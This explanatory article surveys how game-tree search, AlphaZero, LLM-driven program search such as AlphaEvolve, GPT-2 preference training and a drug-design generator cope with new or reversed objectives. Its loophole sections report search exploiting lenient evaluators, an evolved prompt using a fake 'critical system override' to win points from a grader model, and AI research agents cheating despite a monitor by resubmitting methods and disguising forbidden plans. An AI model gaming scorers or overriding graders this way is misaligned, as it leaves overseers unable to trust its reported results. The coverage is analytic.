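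Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss 0, C is √2, and the program has visited a position ten times. Move A has won five of its seven tries and move B has won one of three. A gets 0.71 + 0.81 = 1.53, and B gets 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.57, so the program tries B next even though A has the better record. If B keeps losing, its average falls and its bonus shrinks, and the program goes back to A. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

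Only the score at the end of a playout depends on the objective. The rules determine which moves are legal, the playouts are random, and the UCT formula works with any averages. If a user gives 1 to the player who gets checkmated and 0 to the other, the same program will play to lose. It will also treat the opponent as playing to lose, since the opponent's averages come from the same scores. The program must discard its old tree, because its averages measure how well each move served the old objective.

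This flexibility takes a lot of computation. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) used 10,000 repetitions for each move to get close to the best play in many simple games, and a single trial of one game could take up to two days. Playing random moves can also be a poor way to evaluate a position in which a player must find one exact sequence to survive.

### General game playing

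In *general game playing*, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and have to play it without help from a programmer. Such a program interprets the new game's rules at run time, according to *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026). Barney Pell's Metagamer did this for chess-like games in 1992. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a group at Stanford University later started competitions in which the rules are written in a description language similar to the programming language Prolog. Monte Carlo tree search suits these competitions because it needs no knowledge of a particular game. The rules include who wins, so a user can reverse the objective by editing them.

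Researchers now have large collections of games for this purpose. Ludii, which *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) used for its experiments, contains more than 1,000 games written in one description language, along with several standard search programs that can play them.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tried to find a better general search algorithm. They divided a game-playing program into a *mechanism* shared by every game and *knowledge* specific to one game. The mechanism decides which branches to explore, how to pass results back up the tree and which move to play. The knowledge consists of a rule that suggests moves, an estimate of each player's final payoff and, for games with hidden information such as poker, a way to guess what the other players hold. Language models repeatedly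 rewrote both parts, and the researchers kept versions that played well.

The researchers separated the two parts because programs evolved as a single piece overfitted to the quirks of individual games. They tested the resulting mechanisms in more than 400 environments, including games not used in development, against 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search with the same computing budget. The mechanism from their most consistent run ranked first in all four groups of tests. This result is good evidence that one planner can serve hundreds of different objectives, although the researchers changed the games' rules and knowledge along with the objectives.

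These rankings compare general methods with each other, so they don't measure how far a general player falls behind a specialist such as Stockfish. A large gap in chess would be unsurprising, because engines contain so much specialist knowledge. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, for example, Andscacs has about 200 evaluation features, which its author tuned on 750,000 positions. Some games also need a different kind of planner. Li and colleagues point out that the usual forms of tree search cannot find poker strategies that are safe from exploitation by a clever opponent, while methods that can find them tend not to scale to games with very many possible moves.

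### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, combines tree search with a trained network. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, the *move prior*, and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. The estimate replaces the random playout. The prior affects selection through the PUCT formula,

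PUCT = Q + C·P·√N / (1 + n),

where P is the move's prior probability and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. Moves that the network considers promising get a larger bonus, so the search spends most of its time on them.

AlphaZero's training builds the objective into the network that guides its search. The program plays against itself, records each result as *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)², where *v* is the network's predicted result. It also adjusts the network's prior over moves to match the moves that the search chose. If a user then reverses the scores for winning and losing but keeps the network, the search will use the new scores only when it reaches the end of a game. Everywhere else, it will rely on value estimates and move priors learned under the old objective.

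A misleading prior can keep the search from trying a good move for a long time. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.99 and the right move 0.01. If the first move keeps an average score of 0.5, untried moves start at 0, and the exploration constant C is 1, the search will not try the right move until it has visited the position about 2,700 times. For comparison, AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in its training games for the chess-variant study described below.

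The shape of AlphaZero's network also ties it to one game. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero less general than the Stanford-style programs because a person has to design its input and output layers for each game, while those programs build what they need from the rules. AlphaZero does use the exact rules in its search, whereas its successor MuZero uses a learned model of the game.

### Nine variants of chess

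In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero to explore nine small changes to the rules of chess. They trained a new network from scratch for each variant, with the same settings and a million training steps each time. The study shows that one learning method can master many objectives, but it produced a different planner for each.

One of the nine variants, "Stalemate=win", changes only the objective. The legal moves are the same as in classical chess, but a player who leaves the opponent with no legal move wins, even without giving check. The researchers compared the networks' opening preferences and used 10,000 fast games per variant to estimate the value of each piece in pawns. The first column of figures below shows how unlikely typical classical openings were under the new network's move prior, with 0 meaning no difference.

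| Variant | Change | Difference in openings | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 0 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate counts as a win | 2.59 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Self-capture | Players may take their own pieces | 5.24 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 11.89 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
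| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move sideways | 24.23 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The opening measure is logarithmic. A typical classical opening was about 13 times less likely under the prior for Stalemate=win, but about 33 billion times less likely under the prior for Pawn-sideways. So the new objective changed the openings far less than some of the new moves did. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who worked on the study, judged that the stalemate rule has little effect before the endgame. This fits Muller's claim that strategies for different goals can coincide until late in a game.

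It also suggests that a classical network would guide play fairly well in Stalemate=win. The researchers did not test this directly, but they estimated how many extra moves a classical player would need to consider to match a specialist in each variant. For Stalemate=win, the number began near zero and rose slowly as the opening went on. A classical network should do much worse when the variant adds moves. The network gives those moves a prior of zero, so if untried moves start at 0, the value of a draw, the search will ignore them until every other move looks worse than a draw. Yet when AlphaZero trained on Torpedo chess, which adds pawn moves, 94% of its games contained at least one of them.

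### Keeping the network when the world changes

Tamassia and Böhmer tested what happens without retraining, using a much simpler task. Their agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, passing through gaps in two horizontal walls. They trained AlphaZero networks with the first gap on the left and the second on the right, or the other way round, and then moved the gaps. The search always used a correct model of the new maze, but the network's predictions were still based on the old one.

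When both gaps switched sides, standard AlphaZero performed badly, and even a fairly large amount of search barely helped. The network gave high values to tiles next to the old gap, which was now solid wall. Bumping into the wall left the agent where it was and carried no penalty, so the search kept returning to the same tile. Only the discount for delay lowered that tile's value. With unlimited time, the search would eventually correct the error.

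The researchers then kept the network but changed the search in three ways. They removed the exploration bonus so that the search looked further ahead, kept the useful part of the tree after each move, and stopped the search from visiting the same tile twice on one path. The agent then found nearly the best route in every maze, even with a small budget. Without the ban on repeated tiles, it almost always failed in the two reversed mazes. Replacing PUCT with UCT, which ignores the move prior, helped standard AlphaZero in some of the less drastic cases, but it remained far behind the new method. This suggests that the value estimates were probably a bigger problem than the prior.

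The goal stayed in the bottom-right corner throughout, so the network was wrong only about the route. Moving the goal could make the problem harder, because the improved search follows the network's value estimates more closely than standard AlphaZero does, and those estimates would lead it toward the old corner. Another approach is to vary the task during training. Tamassia and Böhmer cite earlier experiments with Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, an extended form of tic-tac-toe, in which AlphaZero adapted better to new configurations after training on a diverse set.

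## Program search that works for any scoring function

In *program search*, the user writes an evaluator, a language model proposes programs, and the system keeps those that score well. The model has already learned from code written for many different purposes, so the user can change the objective by writing another evaluator, without retraining the model. By contrast, the researchers who used AlphaZero to study chess variants had to train a new network for each variant, because each network learned which moves were good under one set of rules.

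### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which established the method. Language models often make plausible mistakes, and FunSearch filtered these out by running every program the model wrote. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points of a grid as possible without any three lying in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins.

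Its successor is AlphaEvolve, described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and thousands of samples are enough. The user provides a rough starting program and marks the parts that may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

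1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others that may offer useful ideas.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and a description of the problem into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as passages to find and replace.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and returns one or more scores.
5. The program goes into the database with its scores.

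If the database kept only the best programs, they would soon all resemble each other. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one, and the other evolves several populations separately.

For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search procedure rather than a direct description of the answer. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. A single slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

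Programmers had been evolving code for decades before this. In genetic programming, the system changes programs with a fixed set of operations, such as replacing a random piece of one program or swapping pieces between two. These operations take no account of what the code is for, so most changes make it worse or break it. Novikov and colleagues point out that people had to write the operations by hand and often found it hard to suit them to a problem.

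A language model can read the program and the problem description and propose purposeful changes. When AlphaEvolve worked on faster ways to multiply matrices, for example, the model added random noise to help the search explore, and a penalty that pushed numbers toward whole and half values, which make the final method exact. The evaluator's scores still determined which changes were kept.

### One loop with two evaluators

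Suppose a user wants to fit five circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The starting program arranges five equal circles like the dots on a die, each with a radius of 0.207. The evaluator checks that every circle is inside the square and that no two overlap. If the arrangement passes, the evaluator returns the sum of the radii, which is 1.036 for the starting program. Otherwise, it returns 0.

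The language model might propose enlarging the four outer circles to a radius of 0.25, where they touch each other. If it leaves the middle circle unchanged, that circle overlaps the others and the program scores 0. If it also shrinks the middle circle to 0.104, the program scores 1.104 and becomes a likely parent for the next round.

Suppose the user has five jobs, which take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, and two identical machines. The starting program gives each job in turn to whichever machine is free first, and the last job ends after 7 hours. The new evaluator checks that every job appears exactly once and returns the negative of the finishing time, because AlphaEvolve maximizes scores. The language model might then write a program that tries all 32 ways of dividing the jobs. This program puts the two three-hour jobs on one machine and the rest on the other, so all the jobs finish after 6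 hours and the score rises from −7 to −6.

To get from circles to jobs, the user has to rewrite:

- the evaluator, including its checks and its formula for the score;
- the starting program, which must now return a schedule;
- the description of the problem, with any hints.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to encryption code, lists the same three inputs. The language model, the code that builds prompts and the rules for selecting programs do not change. The user should also empty the database, because the scores stored in it measure how well programs pack circles.

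Some changes of objective are much smaller. If the user wants the smallest of the five circles to be as large as possible, only the scoring formula has to change. The die pattern then scores 0.207 and beats the uneven packing, which scores 0.104. No part of the loop has to be retrained, whereas AlphaZero's network and the robot's table of values would have to be.

### How well it works across problems

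Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from at least five branches of mathematics. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Many of the results it only matched may already be the best possible.

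These records are hard to beat because they often come from experts or programs that concentrated on one problem. DeepMind, for example, had earlier built an AI system just for matrix multiplication. The more general AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. Its method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. The specialized system still held the record of 47 for the narrower case of arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1.

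Google also used the system on its own computers, with very different evaluators:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What the evaluator measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers | Performance in a simulator on past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Rule for splitting up matrix multiplications in AI training | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average than the experts' rule |
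| Attention code in a large AI model | Running time, with checks on random inputs | 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Area and power, with checks that it still worked | Removed unnecessary bits |

The data-center result is the most convincing, because Google tested the rule on workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen and then measured the gain after deployment. The circuit result is weaker, since other design tools later found the same improvement independently.

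Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's first year, reports many more uses. AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20%. The company chose these examples and didn't report how many attempts failed, so they show the range of objectives the loop can serve but not how often it succeeds.

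### The 67-problem study

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's successes and failures on 67 problems, including some the team tried only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could perhaps have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team, often without expertise in the field, needed a day or two.

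AlphaEvolve did well at packing shapes and at constructions with algebraic structure. It also rediscovered the best known solution to the "moving sofa" problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. When the researchers asked for programs that worked for every size of a problem, it found the best arrangement of tiles for a 2025 Mathematical Olympiad question that no leading AI model could solve at the time.

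AlphaEvolve struggled with analytic number theory, which studies whole numbers and primes using calculus. Tao (2025), who co-wrote the study, reported in his blog post *math discovery at scale* that even expert hints didn't help much there. AlphaEvolve also found no counterexamples to famous conjectures, perhaps because those conjectures are true. A search for examples can't show this, because it can't prove that no better example exists.

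The researchers usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. Tao explained that they could adapt many prompts and checking programs from one problem to similar ones. But a good evaluator can take much longer to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. Some of the competence therefore comes from the user, who has to supply it again for each new objective.

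### Successors and simpler rivals

Other groups have built their own versions, so the method does not depend on Google's models or code. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used another open-source version, OpenEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible but without certain patterns. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager there.

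The loop can be very simple. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten records for $28 with one Python script that called a model once per round and kept no database of programs. A separate plug-in held the targets and the checking program.

The evidence is mixed on how much evolving programs contributes to these systems' results. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem, and it did worse when the language model always received the original program instead of improved ones. But in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared two simple methods with popular evolutionary systems in four areas, including mathematical bounds and machine-learning competitions, and the simple methods did as well or better in all four. Gideoni and colleagues concluded that the setup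 around the search mattered more than its details.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four open-source systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines of code were identical to lines deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the full run's best score, so late progress in these runs came mostly from adjusting numbers. The runs had only 100 rounds each, far fewer than AlphaEvolve typically uses, so a longer search might find more new ideas.

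These results suggest that much of the skill that transfers between objectives is in the language model, and that elaborate selection rules add less than their designers hoped.

### Safety benchmarks as the objective

The same approach can direct a research project if someone can score its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

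Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read about earlier methods, wrote a training program and used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code. For each new failure, the researchers changed the briefing, the safety tests and usually the model being trained. The agents and the rest of the system stayed the same.

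The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of 0. Using the geometric mean stopped agents from improving their results on one test at the expense of the others.

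For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers used only one test as the objective, the improvement did not generalize. For seven of the failures, they collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. This comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts.

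In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the tests with automated audits of a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and raised its audit score to 65% after about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The method therefore worked when the metric changed as well as when the targeted failure changed, although every objective still measured some form of safer behavior.

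### Objectives that the loop cannot use

According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), program search requires that a program can express the solution and that a computer can score it with a reasonably reliable measure. Solutions can include objects that a program describes or builds, and other researchers have used similar loops to design molecules. But AlphaEvolve can't pursue an objective that requires someone to run a laboratory experiment by hand, and work such as a research proposal has no obvious automatic score. Chen and colleagues note that their agents likewise have no score to improve when an alignment failure is too new or too rare to have a test.

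The score must also give partial credit. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. An evaluator that counted touching pairs would give the same score to a pair that nearly touched and a pair far apart, so the search would have no signal that it was getting closer. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders, even though both scores have the same ideal solution.

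### Loopholes in the evaluator

Program search can also find high-scoring solutions that the user did not want. Tao described a problem that asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny rounding error, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so that their distances differed by less than that error. In the sofa problem, an evaluator that checks the sofa only at certain moments would let it pass through a wall between those moments, so the researchers counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times.

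Another experiment used a logic puzzle in which AlphaEvolve's programs could question a cheaper language model. Readers of Tao's post picked out the winning question, which contained a fake "critical system override" and an order for the model to tell the truth. The question earned a perfect score without solving the puzzle as intended.

Overfitting to the tests used for scoring is a less obvious loophole. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a programming contest's public tests and rescored them on its private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

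Some agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried shortcuts that they knew were against the rules, even though a monitor checked their code. A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied a test's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts.

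Swapping the objective worked in the polygon and sofa problems. The search optimized for the evaluator's score, but the user had written an evaluator that rewarded the wrong thing. Such mistakes do more harm when the search is more capable, because it is more likely to find them.

### What the language model already knows

The evaluator scores every program by the same rule, but the language model finds some good programs much more easily than others. Tao reported that when the best answer to a problem was a bell curve, AlphaEvolve often guessed it almost immediately. The researchers had to disguise such problems heavily to make it try anything else. In another case, its construction was essentially the same as one in a published paper the team had not known about. They couldn't tell whether the model had learned it in training or found it independently. Where AlphaEvolve beat every published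 result, Tao was confident that it had not simply remembered the answer.

A hint can make a large difference even when the objective stays the same. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a plane built from a finite number system with *q* elements. For every point of the plane, such a set must contain all the other points on some line through it. The plane has *q*² points, and AlphaEvolve at first left out only about *q* log *q* of them. The researchers then told it that a construction leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually left out about that many. For a *q* of around 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about a million points instead of about a hundred thousand.

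## Reversed objectives in a language model and a drug-design program

A user can reverse a scoring function by putting a minus sign in front of it. The outcomes that ranked last then rank first, and the function still distinguishes between outcomes as well as before. OpenAI did this by accident in 2019 while experimenting with its language model GPT-2. Researchers at a drug company later did it on purpose to show how easily someone could misuse their software.

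### The sign error in GPT-2

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and writes by drawing one token after another. GPT-2 normally continues a passage with likely text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained it to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Paid labelers read four continuations of each passage and picked the best. The researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

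A language model trained on such a score alone soon stops writing English. In one test with an automatic score for cheerfulness, the output included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The original model would write y with probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training would write it with probability π(y|x). β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the output of the model in training is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty keeps the text fluent and similar to the text on which the reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices.

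A bug introduced during a reorganization of the code changed the objective to −r − β KL, which rewards bad ratings but still penalizes unnatural text. The bug reversed the sign of the whole reward and reversed the KL term a second time. Without the second reversal, the objective would have been −r + β KL, which also rewards drift and would usually produce gibberish.

The labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run that is going wrong.

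OpenAI has not published the faulty code, so the two steps above are a reconstruction that fits OpenAI's description. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, reconstructs the bug similarly. It adds that conscientious labelers would have made the problem worse, because each low rating helped the reward model recognize explicit text, which the bug then rewarded.

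This case differs from giving a classical planner a new goal, because OpenAI trained the policy again under the reversed reward. The base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights) and the rating data stayed the same. The same base model and training method can therefore serve opposite objectives, though this case doesn't show that a finished policy can switch between them.

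### The best policy before and after the reversal

The effect of the sign follows from a short derivation. For a single passage, training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / ρ(y))],

where the sum runs over all continuations. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all continuations, and let π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The expression then equals β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. Reversing the sign of r while keeping the penalty makes the best policy proportional to ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β).

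Suppose there are only three possible continuations and β is 1:

| Continuation | Base probability | Reward | Best policy for r | Best policy for −r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 57.5% | 37.6% |
| Cheerful | 0.09 | 2 | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Offensive | 0.01 | −5 | 0.004% | 61.9% |

With the reward reversed, the weight of the offensive continuation is 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48. The ordinary one keeps its weight of 0.90, and the cheerful one falls to 0.012. Dividing 1.48 by the total of 2.40 gives the offensive continuation a probability of about 62%, up from 1% in the base model. That probability rises to 99.6% with a weaker penalty (β = 0.5) and falls below 3% with a stronger one (β = 5).

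A fourth continuation shows what a single reversal of the whole expression would do. It is a string of random words with a base probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 0. The objective is now to get as far from π\* as possible, and the best way to do that is to always write the continuation that π\* makes least likely. Writing only the offensive text earns 5 for its bad rating and 4.6 for its rarity. Writing only the random words earns 27.6 for rarity alone, so the best policy is to write only them. With the second flip, the probability of the random words stays below one in a trillion.

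Real gibberish is far less likely than that. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, and the experiment's continuations were 24 tokens long. If the tokens are picked at random, the reward for rarity averages at least 260β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that its scores for ordinary text had a standard deviation of 1, so the ratings would have had little influence unless β was very small.

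A fairly strict penalty can still allow a drastic change in subject. The researchers normally allowed their sentiment models a KL divergence of about 10. If a model writes only one kind of text but otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, its divergence is −log *p*, where *p* is the share of that kind in the base model's output. With a divergence of 10, a model could therefore write only a kind of text that the base model produces once in 22,000 attempts.

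The formula describes a perfect optimizer, but the real one approached the optimum slowly. In a test with a known reward function, policies were still well short of the optimum after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. Nobody published a comparable measurement for the reversed run, so the evidence that it succeeded is OpenAI's description of the output.

### Why one minus sign was enough

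The reward model had to recognize offensive text to penalize it reliably, so it could reward the same text without learning anything more. GPT-2 had learned to write many kinds of text from millions of web pages, so it could already produce offensive text. Reversing the objective is harder in a chess engine because the search must also apply the new objective to every later move by both players. GPT-2 had no opponent, and the reward model scored each finished continuation directly.

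However, the bottom of a scale need not be the opposite of its top. The model wrote explicit text because the instructions had ranked it lowest, even though the opposite of a happy story is presumably a sad one. Reversing a scorer also preserves its mistakes. In the same study, models trained to summarize articles mostly copied whole sentences, probably in part because labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Reversing that reward might produce summaries with no copied sentences, some of which could be good.

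### A toxicity penalty turned into a reward

Drug designers use programs that propose new molecules and score them for useful properties and for likely harm. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, to discuss possible misuses of such software. The company's molecule generator normally penalized predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues made it reward predicted toxicity instead, and it produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

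The team published a commentary on the experiment in 2022. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before", which is why it disturbed them. They synthesized none of the molecules and chose not to narrow down the list, even on a computer.

The experiment is good evidence that the generator could optimize for the reversed score, but much weaker evidence that it could find toxic molecules, because the only measure of success was the toxicity prediction that the program was maximizing. Checking the predictions independently would have required laboratory tests, which the team rightly ruled out. Urbina told Chemistry World that the predictions would obviously include false positives, meaning harmless molecules that the program scored as toxic.

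In *A different shade of grey*, a critical response, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that the reversal was easy and thought most people in the field already knew it. Any algorithm that searches for lower toxicity can search for higher toxicity instead. But von Csefalvay considered it very unlikely that an AI-generated chemical weapon would ever become a practical threat. The models capture only part of what a molecule does and can't reliably predict whether anyone could make it at a reasonable cost. Many drug candidates that look good on a computer later fail for these reasons, and a weapon would have to meet further requirements that the score doesn't measure.

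Other outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs, told Scientific American that ideas that seem possible in theory have repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist, thought a fast supply of candidates could still speed up harmful work. The company's researchers proposed controls on who can use such software. Von Csefalvay feared that alarm about the study would lead to rules that hinder research without making anyone safer.

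Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) returned to the subject that July in a one-page letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use*. "Dual-use" research can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Ekins told Scientific American that these tools have a lot of value and the team did not want to portray them as bad, but that people should consider their "dark side".

### When the reversed score misleads

The same predictor can be very good for avoiding something and poor for finding it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of 100,000 molecules are dangerous, and that a predictor flags 900 of them along with 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. A drug designer who discards every flagged molecule loses some good candidates, but only 100 of the remaining 94,150 are dangerous, or about 0.1%. Someone who keeps the flagged molecules instead has 5,850, and about 85% of them are harmless.

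Search makes this worse because a generator that looks for the highest score will favor molecules whose scores are too high by mistake, and such mistakes are more common among molecules unlike those the predictor was trained on. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes this weakness in programs that predict how drug molecules attach to proteins. When independent researchers tested such programs on newly published structures, accuracy depended strongly on how similar a structure was to the training data. Those tests did not cover toxicity prediction, but the same problem can affect any learned scorer.

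The GPT-2 experiment had some protection against errors in its reward model. The KL penalty kept the new model's text close to the base model's, where the reward model was more reliable, and the researchers could collect fresh ratings as the text changed. Labelers could also see immediately that the output was offensive, whereas nobody can tell from a molecule's score alone whether it is toxic.

### Reversed and corrupted rewards since 2025

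Developers now often train language models with a program that checks each answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when this checker makes mistakes. They describe it by a single number, J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin toss has 0, and a fully reversed checker has −1. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, their simplified model of training predicts that it changes at the rate

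dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, errors die out, and when it is negative, they take over. A fully reversed checker has the same σ as a perfect one, so at any given *p* it should increase errors exactly as fast as the perfect checker would reduce them.

Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model from Alibaba's Qwen family a reversed reward on newly generated arithmetic problems, and its performance quickly collapsed.

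These collapses provide little evidence about transfer, because giving a wrong answer takes no mathematical skill. The GPT-2 case is somewhat better evidence, since the reversed objective still required fluent writing. In both formulas, any kind of answer the base model never produces stays at zero probability whatever the reward, so a reversal can amplify an existing ability but can't create one.

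Some corrupted rewards appear to improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little to do with correctness. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 percentage points, and rewards for matching incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, according to a later version of the paper, which attributes the effect to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits even if the reward contains no information.

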